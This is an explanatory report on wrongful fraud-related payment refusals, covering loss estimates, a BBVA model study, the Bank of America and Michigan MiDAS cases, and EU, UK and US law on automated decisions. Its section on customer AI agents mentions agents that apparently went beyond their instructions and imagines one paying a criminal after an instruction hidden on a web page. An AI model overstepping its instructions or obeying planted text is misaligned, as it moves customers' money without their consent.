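PNC, a large US bank, says on its page *Payment optimization in the digital era* that false declines cost businesses worldwide $443 billion a year, nearly 70 times as much as fraud. The figure comes from a projection for 2021 alone by the consultancy Aite Group. The study was sponsored by ClearSale, which sells a service that promises to approve more good orders. Aite surveyed 100 executives at US online merchants with revenues between $100 million and just under $1 billion. ClearSale's account of the study does not explain how Aite got from their answers to $443 billion, or which countries the total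 covers.

The $443 billion figure is hard to believe whether it covers the US or the whole world. US online sales in 2021 were $960.1 billion, so a US total of $443 billion would mean merchants wrongly refused orders worth almost half of what they sold. A global total of $443 billion would be about 5% of the $8.81 trillion that Mattei and Inhofe give for worldwide online sales in 2022, including sales between businesses. Aite, by then called Aite-Novarica Group, estimated from a new survey that US false declines totaled $11.1 billion in 2021, or 1.16% of US online sales. Applying the same percentage to worldwide online sales in 2022 would give about $102 billion.

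Mattei and Inhofe's own global total for 2024, $174 billion, is 1.51% of forecast world sales of $11.55 trillion. They assume that merchants everywhere make mistakes as often as 200 merchants in two countries, and they apply the same 1.51% to every year from 2022 to 2027. The predicted rise to $265 billion therefore comes entirely from the sales forecast and is not evidence that fraud systems are getting worse.

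Marchini and Van Dyke gave an older estimate of $118 billion for the value of the declined payments, though many of those customers presumably paid another way. The research firm Javelin combined what US consumers remembered in November 2014 with census data and its own spending forecasts. Consumers don't always know whether their bank declined a payment because it suspected fraud or for some other reason. Riskified, another fraud-prevention vendor, sponsored the work.

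A sale that one shop loses may go to another. Oxford Economics' *Black Boxes and Paradoxes* (2020), produced with the payment processor Checkout.com, put merchants' losses from false declines at $20.3 billion in a year. Competitors gained $12.7 billion of that, so only $7.6 billion of spending was lost overall. PNC uses a wider definition of false decline, which includes payments that fail because the card details are out of date, a problem that a better fraud score wouldn't fix.

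Comparing lost sales with fraud losses is also misleading, because a shop that refuses an order loses the profit on the sale but keeps the goods. Mattei and Inhofe's $174 billion in lost sales is about six times the $29 billion that they expected merchants to lose to fraud in 2024. At a 10% profit margin, however, the lost profit is about $17 billion, which is less than the fraud losses. It could exceed them if enough customers never come back. In Javelin's survey, 32% of those who had been declined said they stopped shopping with the merchant, and another 26% said they shopped there less.

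### How BBVA cut its false positives

Better information about each card can reduce false positives without letting more fraud through. *Solving the "false positives" problem in fraud prediction* (Wedge, Kanter and colleagues, 2017) tested this with data from the Spanish bank BBVA. The bank's system at the time scored each payment using only that payment's details. The new model also used the card's history, such as its average payment, the usual time between payments and the number of countries where the customer had used it.

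Software produced these features by applying and combining simple operations on the records. For example, it could extract the hour of each past payment and then average the hours. A purchase at 3 a.m. stands out on a card that its owner uses only at lunchtime, even if the amount and the shop are ordinary. A random forest, a model in which many decision trees vote, turned about 236 features into a score.

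The researchers compared the systems on 1.85 million past payments, with each system catching about 89% of the fraud.

| | BBVA's system | New model | New model, adjusted for amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate payments flagged | 289,124 | 53,592 | 133,254 |
| Precision | 12% | 41% | 22% |
| Cost of false positives | €319,000 | €39,000 | €184,000 |
| Cost of missed fraud | €125,000 | €639,000 | €72,000 |
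| Total cost | €445,000 | €678,000 | €255,000 |

At first the new model cut false positives by 81% but cost the bank more overall. It missed about as many frauds as the old system, but the ones it missed were much larger. Wedge and colleagues therefore multiplied each payment's score by its amount before applying the threshold. With this change, false positives fell by only 54%, the paper's headline figure, but the bank saved about €190,000.

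The saving depends on the cost the researchers assigned to a false positive. They assumed that half of the wrongly refused sales would not go through on the same card, and that BBVA would lose its 1.75% fee on those. A wrongly refused payment of €100 therefore cost the bank 87.5 cents on average, while a missed fraud of €100 cost it the full €100. With those costs, the bank saves money by flagging any payment with a fraud risk above about 0.9%.

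This calculation leaves out the shop's lost profit and the customer's wasted time. If avoiding each of the 155,870 false positives had saved the customer and the shop even €5 combined, their total benefit would have been about €780,000, four times the bank's saving.

All the test payments came from cards that had suffered fraud at some point. About 2.3% of these payments were fraudulent, compared with roughly 0.014% of the 900 million payments in the bank's full records, so precision on ordinary cards would be far lower. The comparison between the systems is still informative, and payment firms have since made customer history a standard input. Precision remained about as high when the histories were updated only every 35 days, though the saving fell by about €67,000.

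### Who gets refused more often

A fraud model can be equally well calibrated for two groups and still lead a bank to refuse legitimate payments from one group far more often. Suppose a bank refuses payments with a fraud risk above 5%, and receives 10,000 payments from new customers and 10,000 from established ones. The bank knows too little about some new customers to rule fraud out, so 1,500 of their payments have a risk of 10%, compared with only 100 from established customers. If these scores are right, the bank wrongly refuses 1,350 payments from new customers and 90 from established ones. A legitimate payment from a new customer is therefore about 15 times as likely to be refused.

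Wrongful declines are a problem for anyone with little payment history for a model to work with. Some field evidence comes from the vendor Forter, which found that merchants with weak fraud tools were five to seven times as likely to decline people new to online shopping, according to PaymentsNext's *Shocking cost of lost business from false customer declines*. Forter examined a huge number of transactions, but the figure covers all declines, and some of those newcomers may have been fraudsters. Forter also has a commercial interest in the finding because it sells fraud prevention tools.

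The clearest measured gap is by age. Pombal and colleagues ran a retraining experiment on past data. By the end, the model was flagging 30% of honest older applicants for bank accounts, six times the rate the bank would have believed.

Other researchers can study the same problem with the Bank Account Fraud (BAF) datasets, which Deng used for a stress test. The datasets contain artificial account applications, and several versions deliberately include differences between age groups. They are useful for comparing how models handle such differences, but a gap in BAF does not measure how banks treat older customers.

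Other measured gaps come from the checks around the model. The card-scanning check that Din and colleagues studied often failed on slow, cheap phones, and the scam warnings that Akesson and colleagues tested discouraged older people from making genuine payments more than they discouraged young adults. False decline rates also vary with merchant size. Mattei and Inhofe found rates above 3% at 74% of merchants with annual sales under $1 billion, compared with 19% of larger ones.

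Travellers, migrants and small firms are probably stopped more often than other customers, because their ordinary payments resemble fraud. A traveller pays from a new place, perhaps with a local SIM card that can't receive the bank's passcode. A migrant may have a short history with the bank and send money abroad every month. A small building firm pays new suppliers irregular and sometimes large amounts. This conclusion is inferred from how fraud systems work, and without measured error rates for these groups, it is unknown how much more often they are stopped.

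A firm could answer the question with a random holdout, but only if the firm is large. Suppose a bank's card system blocks 10,000 payments a month and releases 1% of them at random. If travellers make 5% of the blocked payments, the bank learns the outcome of about five travellers' payments a month. It would need a year to collect 60, and an unusual problem affecting a small group could go unnoticed for much longer.

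### Bank of America's fraud filter

Some errors affect only one group of customers because the firm uses the filter only on them. In 2020, Bank of America distributed unemployment benefits in 12 US states on prepaid debit cards. When a cardholder reported a withdrawal they hadn't made, bank staff might compare the location of the withdrawal with the customer's home address, look at footage from the cash machine or call the customer. These reports surged that summer, as the pandemic kept unemployment high.

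According to the *Consent Order* (2022) issued by the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the bank introduced an automated filter on 28 September 2020 that checked each report against three indicators, which the order does not name. If a report matched any one of them, the bank automatically concluded that there had been no unauthorised payment, rejected the claim and froze the account. People who reported a theft could therefore also lose access to their remaining benefits, and the bank would not accept new benefit payments into a frozen account.

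No one at the bank examined individual cases, though the bank had considered it. In an internal presentation that September, it acknowledged that identifying fraud would require detailed review of specific accounts, which "given the volume, is unmanageable". The CFPB concluded that the bank knew or should have known that the filter would catch honest people.

The bank also ran the filter on more than 11,000 claims from California that it had already investigated and paid, decided that they were invalid, and took the money back. Until at least December 2021, it corrected these reversals only for customers who asked it to reconsider.

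Getting an account unfrozen was very hard. In California, the letters rejecting claims did not mention that the bank had frozen the account. Customers generally had to prove their identity again to the state's benefits department, which the bank had not told about the filter. In July 2020 the department had about 1,400 staff for 6.7 million calls a week, and in August it resolved 1% of its calls. Until March 2021, the only exception to this requirement was for customers whose hardship complaints reached the bank's executives through a politician, a lawyer, a legal aid group or the media.

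The bank relied on the filter for more than eight months, until 8 June 2021. For about two of those months, an error prevented the freezes from taking effect. The bank noticed the error and froze most of the affected accounts in December 2020. From 18 March 2021 it used a milder block, which customers could lift by verifying their identity directly with the bank. The freezes left people without benefits for weeks and sometimes months. Some missed bills, and some faced eviction, foreclosure or the repossession of their cars.

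The CFPB found that the filter had wrongly rejected about 188,000 claims, and that the bank had relied on it for claims from over 100,000 cardholders. The order does not state how many claims the filter rejected in total, so these numbers do not give an error rate. The share of rejections that were wrong would be 94% if the total was 200,000, and 19% if it was a million.

The bank agreed to the order without admitting or denying the findings. It had to repay the disputed money, add a lump sum for the harm the freeze caused, and let customers with larger losses apply to an independent administrator for more. The order also forbids it to reject these cardholders' claims or freeze their accounts solely because of an automated filter. The CFPB fined the bank $100 million, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, fined it another $125 million. The Comptroller's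 office also required the bank to have a committee oversee the card programme, according to Reg Report's *Actions BofA must take over botching of unemployment benefits card program detailed* (2022).

The CFPB's *Federal Regulators Fine Bank of America $225 Million Over Botched Disbursement* describes a simple set of flags, not sophisticated AI, that set a low bar for freezing benefits. A better model would have made fewer mistakes, but the customers it wrongly flagged would still have had their calls go unanswered.

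### Michigan's MiDAS

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to identify fraudulent benefit claims and impose penalties. MiDAS assessed claimants rather than payments, but as with automatic payment blocking, its findings took effect before anyone had looked at the case.

A common trigger was a mismatch between a claimant's weekly benefits and the quarterly wages their employer reported. The agency spread the wages evenly over the quarter. Someone who earned $6,500 in January, lost the job and claimed benefits in February and March would appear to have earned $500 in each of the 13 weeks, and so to have worked while claiming. The US Department of Labor later disallowed this method. Records obtained by the *Detroit Free Press* also suggest that, because of a data-import fault, the $47 million system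 often accused people without all the information it needed, according to Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*.

The computer did not check what had happened or whether the claimant had meant to deceive anyone. A phone call to the claimant or a weekly wage record from the employer would have settled many cases. The state auditor found that in 2014 the agency had failed to give people proper notice, so they couldn't appeal in time, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). Some innocent people faced fines of tens of thousands of dollars, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016).

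The agency eventually reviewed all the findings that nobody had appealed. The results are in the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017):

| How the agency reached the finding | Findings reviewed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

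Altogether the agency reversed about 44,000 findings, or 70%. The cases from the whole period involved 49,910 people and included nearly 5,000 cases that had gone through appeals.

A different figure, 93%, is much better known. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that it comes from an earlier review of only some of the cases. Open Minds gives 92%, the share of appeals in which fraud was not upheld. People who appeal are more likely to have a good case, so that figure can't be applied to everyone accused. The 85% is the best estimate for the computer working alone because it covers all the findings the computer made alone that had not been appealed. It is a share of MiDAS's accusations, not of all claimants.

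In most of the reversed cases, the agency concluded that people had received money they weren't entitled to but had not intended fraud. It also reversed findings based on averaged wages unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, which many employers didn't. Some of those accusations may have been true, but the agency had punished people without being able to prove fraud.

The findings that an investigator had handled were about half as likely to be reversed, but the agency did not choose those cases at random, so the investigators may not account for the whole difference. Nearly half of these findings were still reversed. Partway through the review of these cases, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) attributed 72% of the reversals to averaged wages. Staff had evidently accepted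 the computer's averages instead of asking for the weekly figures. Another 15% of the reversals came after the agency reached the claimant and learned something new.

The agency stopped issuing automatic fraud findings in August 2015 and left the decisions to trained staff. By August 2017 it was refunding more than $20.8 million, or roughly $470 per reversed finding. Many people were owed no refund because the agency had never collected the penalty. The refunds returned wrongly collected money but did not compensate people for living under an accusation of fraud for two or more years.

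### When the customer sends an AI agent

Bank of America's cardholders and Michigan's claimants could clearly say they had done nothing wrong. A payment is harder to classify when an AI agent makes it after logging in with the customer's own password. In October 2026, several large US banks announced restrictions on such agents or were reported to have them. The immediate cause seems to have been the launch of Muse, a personal assistant from Meta, according to the National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026).

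The banks' policies differ:

| Firm | Policy on outside agents |
|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Does not let them log in as the customer |
| Citigroup | Does not let them log in or make transactions |
| Charles Schwab | Blocks unauthorised agents, about 10 to 20 attempts a week |
| Wells Fargo | Allows them at the customer's own risk, under terms effective from 24 November |

Morgan Stanley also blocks outside agents, though a spokesperson said the bank had not seen any rogue ones on its platforms, according to IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts*. Bank of America is restricting outside agents too, and its chief executive wants a human to authorise any money leaving an account, according to IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts*.

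A customer might give an AI assistant their password and ask it to pay a $90 electricity bill. If the assistant does that, the payment is legitimate and blocking it is a false decline. If it misreads the bill and sends $900, the customer authorised the login but not the amount. If it pays someone else because a criminal hid an instruction on a web page, the payment is fraudulent. The bank sees the correct password in all three cases and has no separate record of what the customer asked for.

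The reports do not show that agents have caused widespread harm. According to Gulf News, some agents apparently went beyond their instructions or contacted bank call centres, but there were no confirmed reports of customers losing money. A banking industry source quoted in the article cautioned that the activity isn't automatically unauthorised if the customer chose to share the password. Schwab's count of blocked attempts is also small for a firm of its size, and it doesn't show how many would have done damage.

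Banks also have a financial reason to keep agents out. An assistant could move spare cash from a current account paying about 0.1% to an alternative paying 3.3% to 5%. One estimate in the National Law Review puts the potential cost to banks at $47 billion a year. The customer may want such a transfer. If a bank blocks the transfer and counts it as prevented fraud, its fraud system will look more accurate, and the customer's lost interest will not appear in any error rate.

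It would be more honest to count blocked agents separately until the bank knows what the customer intended. The bank could resolve the electricity bill case in a few seconds by asking the customer to approve the payee and amount on their own phone, provided that the agent can't approve the request itself. It would also help if agents identified themselves. Meta is developing a protocol for this, and Schwab is building a connection that lets agents read balances but not move money. If an agent had its own login, a bank could block it without locking out the customer.

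## What the law requires

The US authorities had to use general consumer law against Bank of America, because the US has no general law on automated decisions. The EU has had one since 2018, a data protection law that restricts decisions software makes alone. EU payment law also requires banks to look for fraud and to pay for some of the fraud they miss. A bank therefore has to block suspicious payments and justify how it does so, and failing to block them usually costs the bank more than failing to justify its methods.

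### Automated decisions under the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The EU's Court of Justice treats this right as a ban, so a firm can break it even if no customer objects.

Human review takes a decision outside Article 22 only if the reviewer can really influence it. The EU's data protection authorities said in 2018 guidelines that the reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled against Uber, which had shut several drivers out of its app for alleged fraud. Uber's staff had looked at the cases, but the court found that their involvement was little more than symbolic. A bank could have the same problem if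 its analysts take five seconds to confirm each account freeze.

The ban has three exceptions:

- The decision is necessary for a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorises the decision and provides suitable safeguards.
- The person has explicitly consented.

The contract exception fits instant transfers fairly well, because there is no time for a person to check them first. A bank can argue that it couldn't offer them without automatic refusals. This argument gets weaker the longer a block lasts. If an account has been frozen for three days, an analyst has had time to review it, and under the 2018 guidelines, automation does not count as necessary if a less intrusive method would work. Consent is of little use because customers must be free to refuse it, and a bank is unlikely to let them opt out of fraud checks.

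A firm that relies on a contract or consent must let the customer obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. Article 22 does not list these rights for decisions authorised by law, which the GDPR's preamble says may include decisions to prevent fraud, but the Court of Justice has held that the safeguards in such a law must include them. Whichever exception the firm uses, a customer who is seriously affected can ask for a person to review the case, though only after the block has taken effect.

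Article 22 protects only individuals. A self-employed builder whose payments to suppliers keep failing can use it, but a building company can't.

### When the score is the decision

Fraud scores often come from a different firm than the one that refuses the payment. A card processor may calculate the score and leave the shop to choose the threshold. The processor could then argue that it only supplies a number and that the shop makes the decision.

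A lender turned down a loan applicant because of a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. The applicant asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The agency explained its method in general terms but withheld the details as a trade secret, and it argued that the lender had made the decision. In December 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the firm that receives it "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan to an applicant with a low score.

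The Court's main reason was that the applicant would otherwise have had no way to get an explanation. The lender couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated, and SCHUFA would not have had to explain it because it hadn't made the decision.

The same reasoning could apply to a payment processor, provided the refusal affects the customer significantly. If a shop's software refuses every order that scores above 0.9, the shop clearly draws strongly on the score. The answer is less obvious if an analyst sees the score alongside the delivery address and order history, and approves a third of the high-scoring orders. The Court set no percentage, but a firm that records how often its analysts depart from the score would have some evidence of whether they are making the decisions themselves.

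### What a firm has to explain

People subject to an automated decision under Article 22 can ask for meaningful information about the logic behind it. The Court of Justice explained what this means in February 2025, in a case involving the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because she failed an automated credit assessment.

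The Court held that the agency must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data, in a form she can understand. Handing over an algorithm or a complex formula is not enough. The Court suggested that the agency could tell her how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different.

A bank might explain a blocked payment by scoring it again with one fact changed. Suppose the bank refuses payments that score above 0.9, and a transfer from a new phone scores 0.93 but would have scored 0.41 from the customer's usual phone. The bank can then tell the customer that the transfer would have gone through from their usual phone. This is more useful to the customer than a TreeSHAP list of the features that raised the score, because the list doesn't show which of them would have changed the outcome.

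Telling a customer that a payment was blocked because it came from an unfamiliar phone also helps a thief, who learns to use the victim's phone next time. The EU Court of Justice did not let firms automatically refuse an explanation because it might reveal a trade secret. A firm that objects must give the information to a data protection authority or a court, which weighs the two sides' interests. The GDPR also lets national laws limit access to information in order to prevent crime, and the secrecy of money-laundering reports can restrict what a bank tells a customer. It may be sensible for a bank to give the main reason for a block but not the threshold that triggered it.

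### Does one refused payment count?

Neither ruling settles whether refusing a single payment affects someone significantly enough for Article 22 to apply. The argument that it doesn't starts from two examples in the GDPR's preamble, the automatic refusal of a credit application and recruitment without human involvement. Both can change a person's life for months or years, but a customer whose card fails in a shoe shop can usually pay another way. Under the 2018 guidelines, it also matters whether an effect is lasting and whether it substantially changes someone's circumstances, behaviour or choices.

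In 2021, the Amsterdam District Court used similar reasoning in a case about Uber, whose software had temporarily blocked drivers after detecting signs of fraud. The court found that the blocks had no significant effect because they had no lasting consequences.

The opposite view is that the effect depends on the customer and the payment. A refused card can leave a traveller without a hotel room, and a refused transfer can cause a buyer to lose a house. The Dun & Bradstreet case concerned a contract worth €10 a month and proceeded on the assumption that Article 22 applied, so a small sum evidently doesn't rule out a significant effect.

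A bank's refusal to make a payment could also count as a decision with legal effects, whatever the amount, in which case there is no need to show that the effect was "significant". EU payment law forbids a bank to refuse an authorised payment if the customer has met the conditions of their contract, unless another law allows it. A refusal therefore denies the customer something they were legally entitled to. This argument doesn't apply to a shop, which is normally free to turn down an order.

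The first view seems right for most everyday refusals that the customer can get round within minutes. It is much harder to defend when the payment is a house deposit, or when the customer has been refused five times in a week. Freezing the account that receives someone's wages almost certainly meets the test, because it can stop them paying rent or buying food. Software can't reliably predict which refused payment will cause serious harm, so the safest policy for a bank is to offer human review of any refusal without waiting for a court to define the boundary.

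### The AI Act's exemption for fraud detection

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets extra requirements for AI systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems that assess people's creditworthiness, with an exception for systems used to detect financial fraud.

Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, control data quality, keep logs and design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, watch for automation bias and override its output. A bank using a high-risk credit model must also assess its effect on people's fundamental rights, and a rejected applicant can ask what role the model played. These rules do not apply to a fraud model that falls under the exception, although the GDPR still does.

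The Act's preamble only briefly explains why fraud detection is treated differently from credit scoring. It says that credit scores can decide who gets loans, housing or a telephone, and can repeat old patterns of discrimination, but that systems "provided for by Union law" to detect fraud should not count as high-risk. The reason appears to be that banks have a legal duty to catch fraud, and new obligations shouldn't interfere with it. Fraud detection also has to work faster than a loan decision and gains more from secrecy.

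The argument against the exception is that fraud detection carries the same dangers as lending. In an experiment by Pombal and colleagues, for example, retrained models increasingly flagged honest older applicants. Freezing an account can also cut a person off from their savings, which refusing a loan does not. A bank needs a model to meet its duty to detect fraud, but that duty doesn't justify exempting the bank from testing the model for discrimination or training the staff who oversee it.

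The scope of the exception is also unclear. The preamble refers to systems provided for by EU law, but the list of high-risk systems exempts those used to detect financial fraud and doesn't mention that condition. A bank's payment monitoring fits both descriptions, while an online shop's fraud model may fit only the second. The shop's model probably isn't high-risk either way, because it doesn't assess creditworthiness. A bank that used one model for both fraud and lending would have to treat the lending use as high-risk.

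The Act classes AI systems as high-risk when authorities use them to grant, reduce or reclaim essential public benefits. A European agency that used machine learning to do what Michigan's MiDAS did would therefore have most of the duties that a bank's fraud team is exempt from.

### The EU Payment Services Regulation

The EU is about to replace its payment rules with a regulation that is much more specific about fraud. The Council adopted its position on 29 October 2026, and the European Parliament has provisionally scheduled its vote for 14 December, according to The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028*. Adoption is very likely, because the Parliament's economic committee backed the regulation by 45 votes to two, and rejecting or amending it now would take a majority of all members. If the EU publishes the regulation between mid-January and the end of March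 2027, the main fraud rules will start to apply between November 2028 and January 2029.

The article numbers below come from the agreed text in the Council of the EU's *Provisional Agreement Resulting from Interinstitutional Negotiations* (2026). At least some of the articles have different numbers in the Council's October position. The rules apply to banks and other payment firms, not to shops.

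#### A duty to monitor every payment

Article 83 requires the paying bank to check each payment for fraud before sending it, and the receiving bank to check it before releasing the money to its customer. Existing EU rules already require payment firms to monitor for fraud. The new rules add that the paying bank must refund a customer who loses money if it can't show that both banks monitored the payment. If the receiving bank failed to monitor it, that bank must then repay the paying bank.

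This makes the receiving bank's records important to the paying bank too. Because there are billions of payments a year, the only practical evidence is a software-generated log of each one. The preamble encourages firms to make "full use of technology such as artificial intelligence".

Article 83 also limits the data the models can use. The paying bank may process the customer's usual behaviour, payment history, device, internet address range and details of the payee. The receiving bank's list is shorter and omits devices, which could make it harder to catch money mules whose accounts share a phone. Device data is a separate category in the paying bank's list, which weakens the argument that a receiving bank may use phone data as "information on the payee".

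#### A duty to stop suspicious payments

Under Article 65, a bank can't refuse a payment if the customer has authorised it and met the conditions in their contract, unless the law provides otherwise. But if the bank has "objectively justified reasons" to suspect fraud, it must suspend the payment. If it lets the payment through anyway, the customer doesn't bear the loss unless they were part of the fraud. The bank has to prove that it followed the rule.

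A bank can't stop a payment just because it is unusual. Someone who normally spends €40 at a time may send €9,000 to a kitchen company because they are buying a kitchen. The preamble describes an unusual payment as a possible early sign of fraud that may need further investigation. If the bank also knows that two customers have reported the receiving account, it has a much better reason to stop the payment. A mismatch in the name check isn't enough by itself either, because customers have the right to go ahead after seeing it.

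The need for justified suspicion fits poorly with how many fraud models work, since they mostly measure how far a payment departs from a customer's habits or resembles past fraud. To rely on a score of 0.8, a bank would probably have to show what produced it and how often payments with such scores prove fraudulent. The regulation doesn't specify a score or probability at which suspicion becomes justified.

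For an ordinary transfer, the bank must contact the customer, explain the risk clearly, and ask for any information it needs. It normally has until the end of the next business day, much less time than the UK's extended hold allows. Instant transfers are exempt from this step. For these, the bank has ten seconds to decide from the data it already has and to notify the customer if it refuses the payment. It can't hold the payment for an analyst to review, so software effectively has to make these decisions.

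A bank that refuses a payment must give its specific reasons and explain how to get the decision corrected, unless another law forbids this. It can't charge a fee for a refusal based on suspected fraud.

#### Two levels of suspicion for the receiving bank

The receiving bank sees a different part of the fraud, such as a week-old account that suddenly gets money from strangers. Article 69 gives it a choice in some cases and a duty in others:

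| Bank | Evidence of fraud | What it does | If it lets a fraudulent payment through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paying | Objectively justified reasons to suspect it | Must suspend the payment | The payer doesn't bear the loss |
| Receiving | Objectively justified reasons to suspect it | May return the money | Article 69 adds no liability |
| Receiving | "Clear and incontrovertible" reasons | Must return the money | The payer doesn't bear the loss |

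The preamble describes the higher standard as strong, consistent and undisputed evidence with no plausible alternative explanation. It says the standard is meant to avoid excessive "de-risking", in which banks drop whole groups of customers because some of them might cause trouble. A new online seller may get dozens of payments from strangers in the first week. Under a lower standard, the seller's bank would have to return that money or risk paying for any of it that turned out to be fraudulent.

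The seller still has less protection than the buyers. When the receiving bank returns the money, Article 69 ensures that the payer is told, but it doesn't require anyone to tell the seller, who may already have sent the goods.

#### Shared warnings about customers

Banks will also have to share data about suspected fraudsters. This can stop a criminal from moving to a new bank after each fraud, but one bank's mistake could also lead other banks to treat an honest customer as a suspect. Article 83a therefore forbids a bank from making decisions that affect its relationship with a customer, such as closing an account or refusing to open one, based solely on shared data that it hasn't assessed. Legal 500's *EU PSD3/PSR* (2026), a summary of the Council's position, describes the same requirement.

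How much protection this gives depends on what counts as assessing the data. The article doesn't require a person to do it, so a bank might claim that its model has assessed a warning by adding it to a score. The preamble, however, rules out withdrawing banking services because of shared data "without detailed investigation", and suggests monitoring the account further. A preamble helps courts interpret a law but doesn't create duties.

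Article 83a is also about the customer relationship. It doesn't clearly prevent a bank from refusing a single payment because of another bank's warning, although Article 65 would still require the bank to have objectively justified reasons.

#### Help from a person, but not review by one

Under Article 51, a bank that blocks a card or another means of payment must assess within two business days whether the reasons still hold. It must lift the block or issue a replacement once they no longer do. Under Article 53, customers must be able to ask for this free of charge at any time. Human support must be available at least during business hours, in an official language of the country where the bank provides the service.

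This would have helped many of Bank of America's cardholders, who spent months trying to reach someone. But it doesn't give customers a right to have a person decide. Software could do the two-day assessment by calculating the score again, and the support worker may only be able to pass on the result. For refused transfers, Article 65 requires a way to contact the bank but doesn't mention human support.

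None of the articles on refusing, returning or monitoring payments, on sharing data, or on blocking cards requires a person to review a block, before or after it takes effect. The preamble comes closest, allowing fully automatic refusals and suspensions only with suitable measures to protect the customer's rights, freedoms and legitimate interests.

That wording closely follows Article 22 of the GDPR. If the new regulation counts as a law authorising automated decisions, the SCHUFA ruling suggests that those measures must include human intervention. But this applies only if the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect, and it is unsettled whether blocking a single payment does, so many customers may not have the right. The Council of the EU and the Parliament could have avoided this uncertainty by adding a sentence on human review to Article 65.

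### Britain and the United States

Britain kept Article 22 of the GDPR after leaving the EU, then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new rules generally allow software to make significant decisions alone, as long as the firm tells people about the decision and lets them respond, contest the outcome and have a person intervene. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

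The Act also defines a solely automated decision as one without meaningful human involvement, so the rules still apply if an analyst approves a freeze without properly reviewing it. British banks no longer need an exception to automate a freeze, but their customers have much the same rights afterwards as customers in the EU.

The Act created a legal basis that lets firms use personal data to detect or prevent crime without weighing their interests against the customer's each time. But a firm that relies on this basis can't make significant decisions by software alone. A bank that wants to freeze accounts automatically has to use another basis, such as ordinary legitimate interests, which does require that weighing.

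The US has no general equivalent of Article 22, only separate laws for particular situations. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that rejects an application must give specific reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. But the Act's implementing regulation excludes a refusal to authorise a purchase at the point of sale, unless the refusal amounts to closing the account, worsening its terms or denying a requested increase in credit. For credit cards, US law therefore explicitly distinguishes one refused payment from a lasting restriction, a distinction EU law leaves open.

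The Electronic Fund Transfer Act requires a bank to investigate when a consumer reports an unauthorised transfer, which is why Bank of America could not lawfully replace investigations with an automatic filter. The Act gives consumers no similar right when a bank wrongly refuses to send a payment.

Some states go further. California has adopted rules on automated decisions that cover financial services, but its privacy law exempts personal data that banks handle under the federal financial privacy law. That exemption covers most of what a bank knows about its account holders.

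| | EU | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significant decision by software alone | Banned unless an exception applies | Generally allowed with safeguards | No general rule |
| Human intervention afterwards | Yes, if the effect is significant | Yes, if the effect is significant | No general right |
| Reasons for one refused card payment | Yes, with some exceptions | Yes, with some exceptions | Not usually |

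### How liability favours blocking

These protections compete with rules that make banks pay for fraud. The Court of Justice strengthened those rules in October 2026 in a Polish case, which European Law Blog's *Payment Fraud and Consumer Protection in EU Law* describes. A woman selling something online followed a link from a supposed buyer to a fake version of her bank's website. The fraudster used her login details and a text-message code to take 3,000 zlotys, about €705. Her bank refused to refund her because it considered her grossly negligent.

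The Court ruled that a bank can't refuse an immediate refund of an unauthorised payment for that reason. The bank must refund the money first and can then try to recover it from the customer. The Polish court had observed that banks rarely followed this order and instead left customers to sue them. The new regulation will partly reverse the ruling by giving a bank with good reason to suspect gross negligence 15 business days to investigate before it decides on a refund.

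In other respects, the regulation increases banks' liability. Consumers will be entitled to a refund if a criminal deceives them by impersonating their bank, unless they were grossly negligent or involved in the fraud. This right does not cover investment scams, romance scams or calls from fake police officers, according to The Paypers. Article 65 may still help some of those victims, because it applies to any payment that the bank had good reason to suspect and failed to stop. In *The strategic impact of PSD3 and PSR*, Ifrim (2026) reports that Scott McInnes of the law firm Bird & Bird expects liability to depend more closely on whether firms meet their duties to prevent fraud.

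If a bank's model gives a payment to a romance scammer a low score and nothing else looks wrong, the bank can show that it monitored the payment and had no reason to stop it. But if a better model gives the same payment a high score and the bank lets it through, the score becomes evidence against the bank. The better model therefore reduces the bank's liability only if the bank acts on its scores, which gives the bank a reason to stop doubtful payments as well as obvious fraud.

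A wrongful refusal costs the bank much less than a payment it has to refund. Under Article 65, the deadlines and the rules on late or failed payments treat a refused payment as one the bank never received. The bank owes the customer an explanation and a way to correct the decision, but the article sets no compensation. National contract law might provide some, and a regulator could penalise a bank that refused payments without justified reasons. Both are less certain than a refund, which the bank must pay within days.

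Greater liability makes it worthwhile for a bank to refuse more payments, as well as to review more. Suppose that wrongly refusing a €1,000 transfer costs the bank €5 in staff time and lost goodwill. If the bank bears 15% of fraud losses, refusing is cheaper once the risk of fraud is above 3.2%. If it bears the whole loss, the threshold falls to 0.5%, even though a payment at that level of risk is 99.5% likely to be legitimate.

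Article 65 should prevent thresholds that low, because a 0.5% risk is hardly a justified reason to suspect fraud. But customers would have to know that the bank had refused their payments on such weak grounds, and the regulation won't make that easy to discover. Under Article 82, firms must report fraud, refunds and refused refunds to regulators at least once a year, but they don't have to report how many legitimate payments they blocked.

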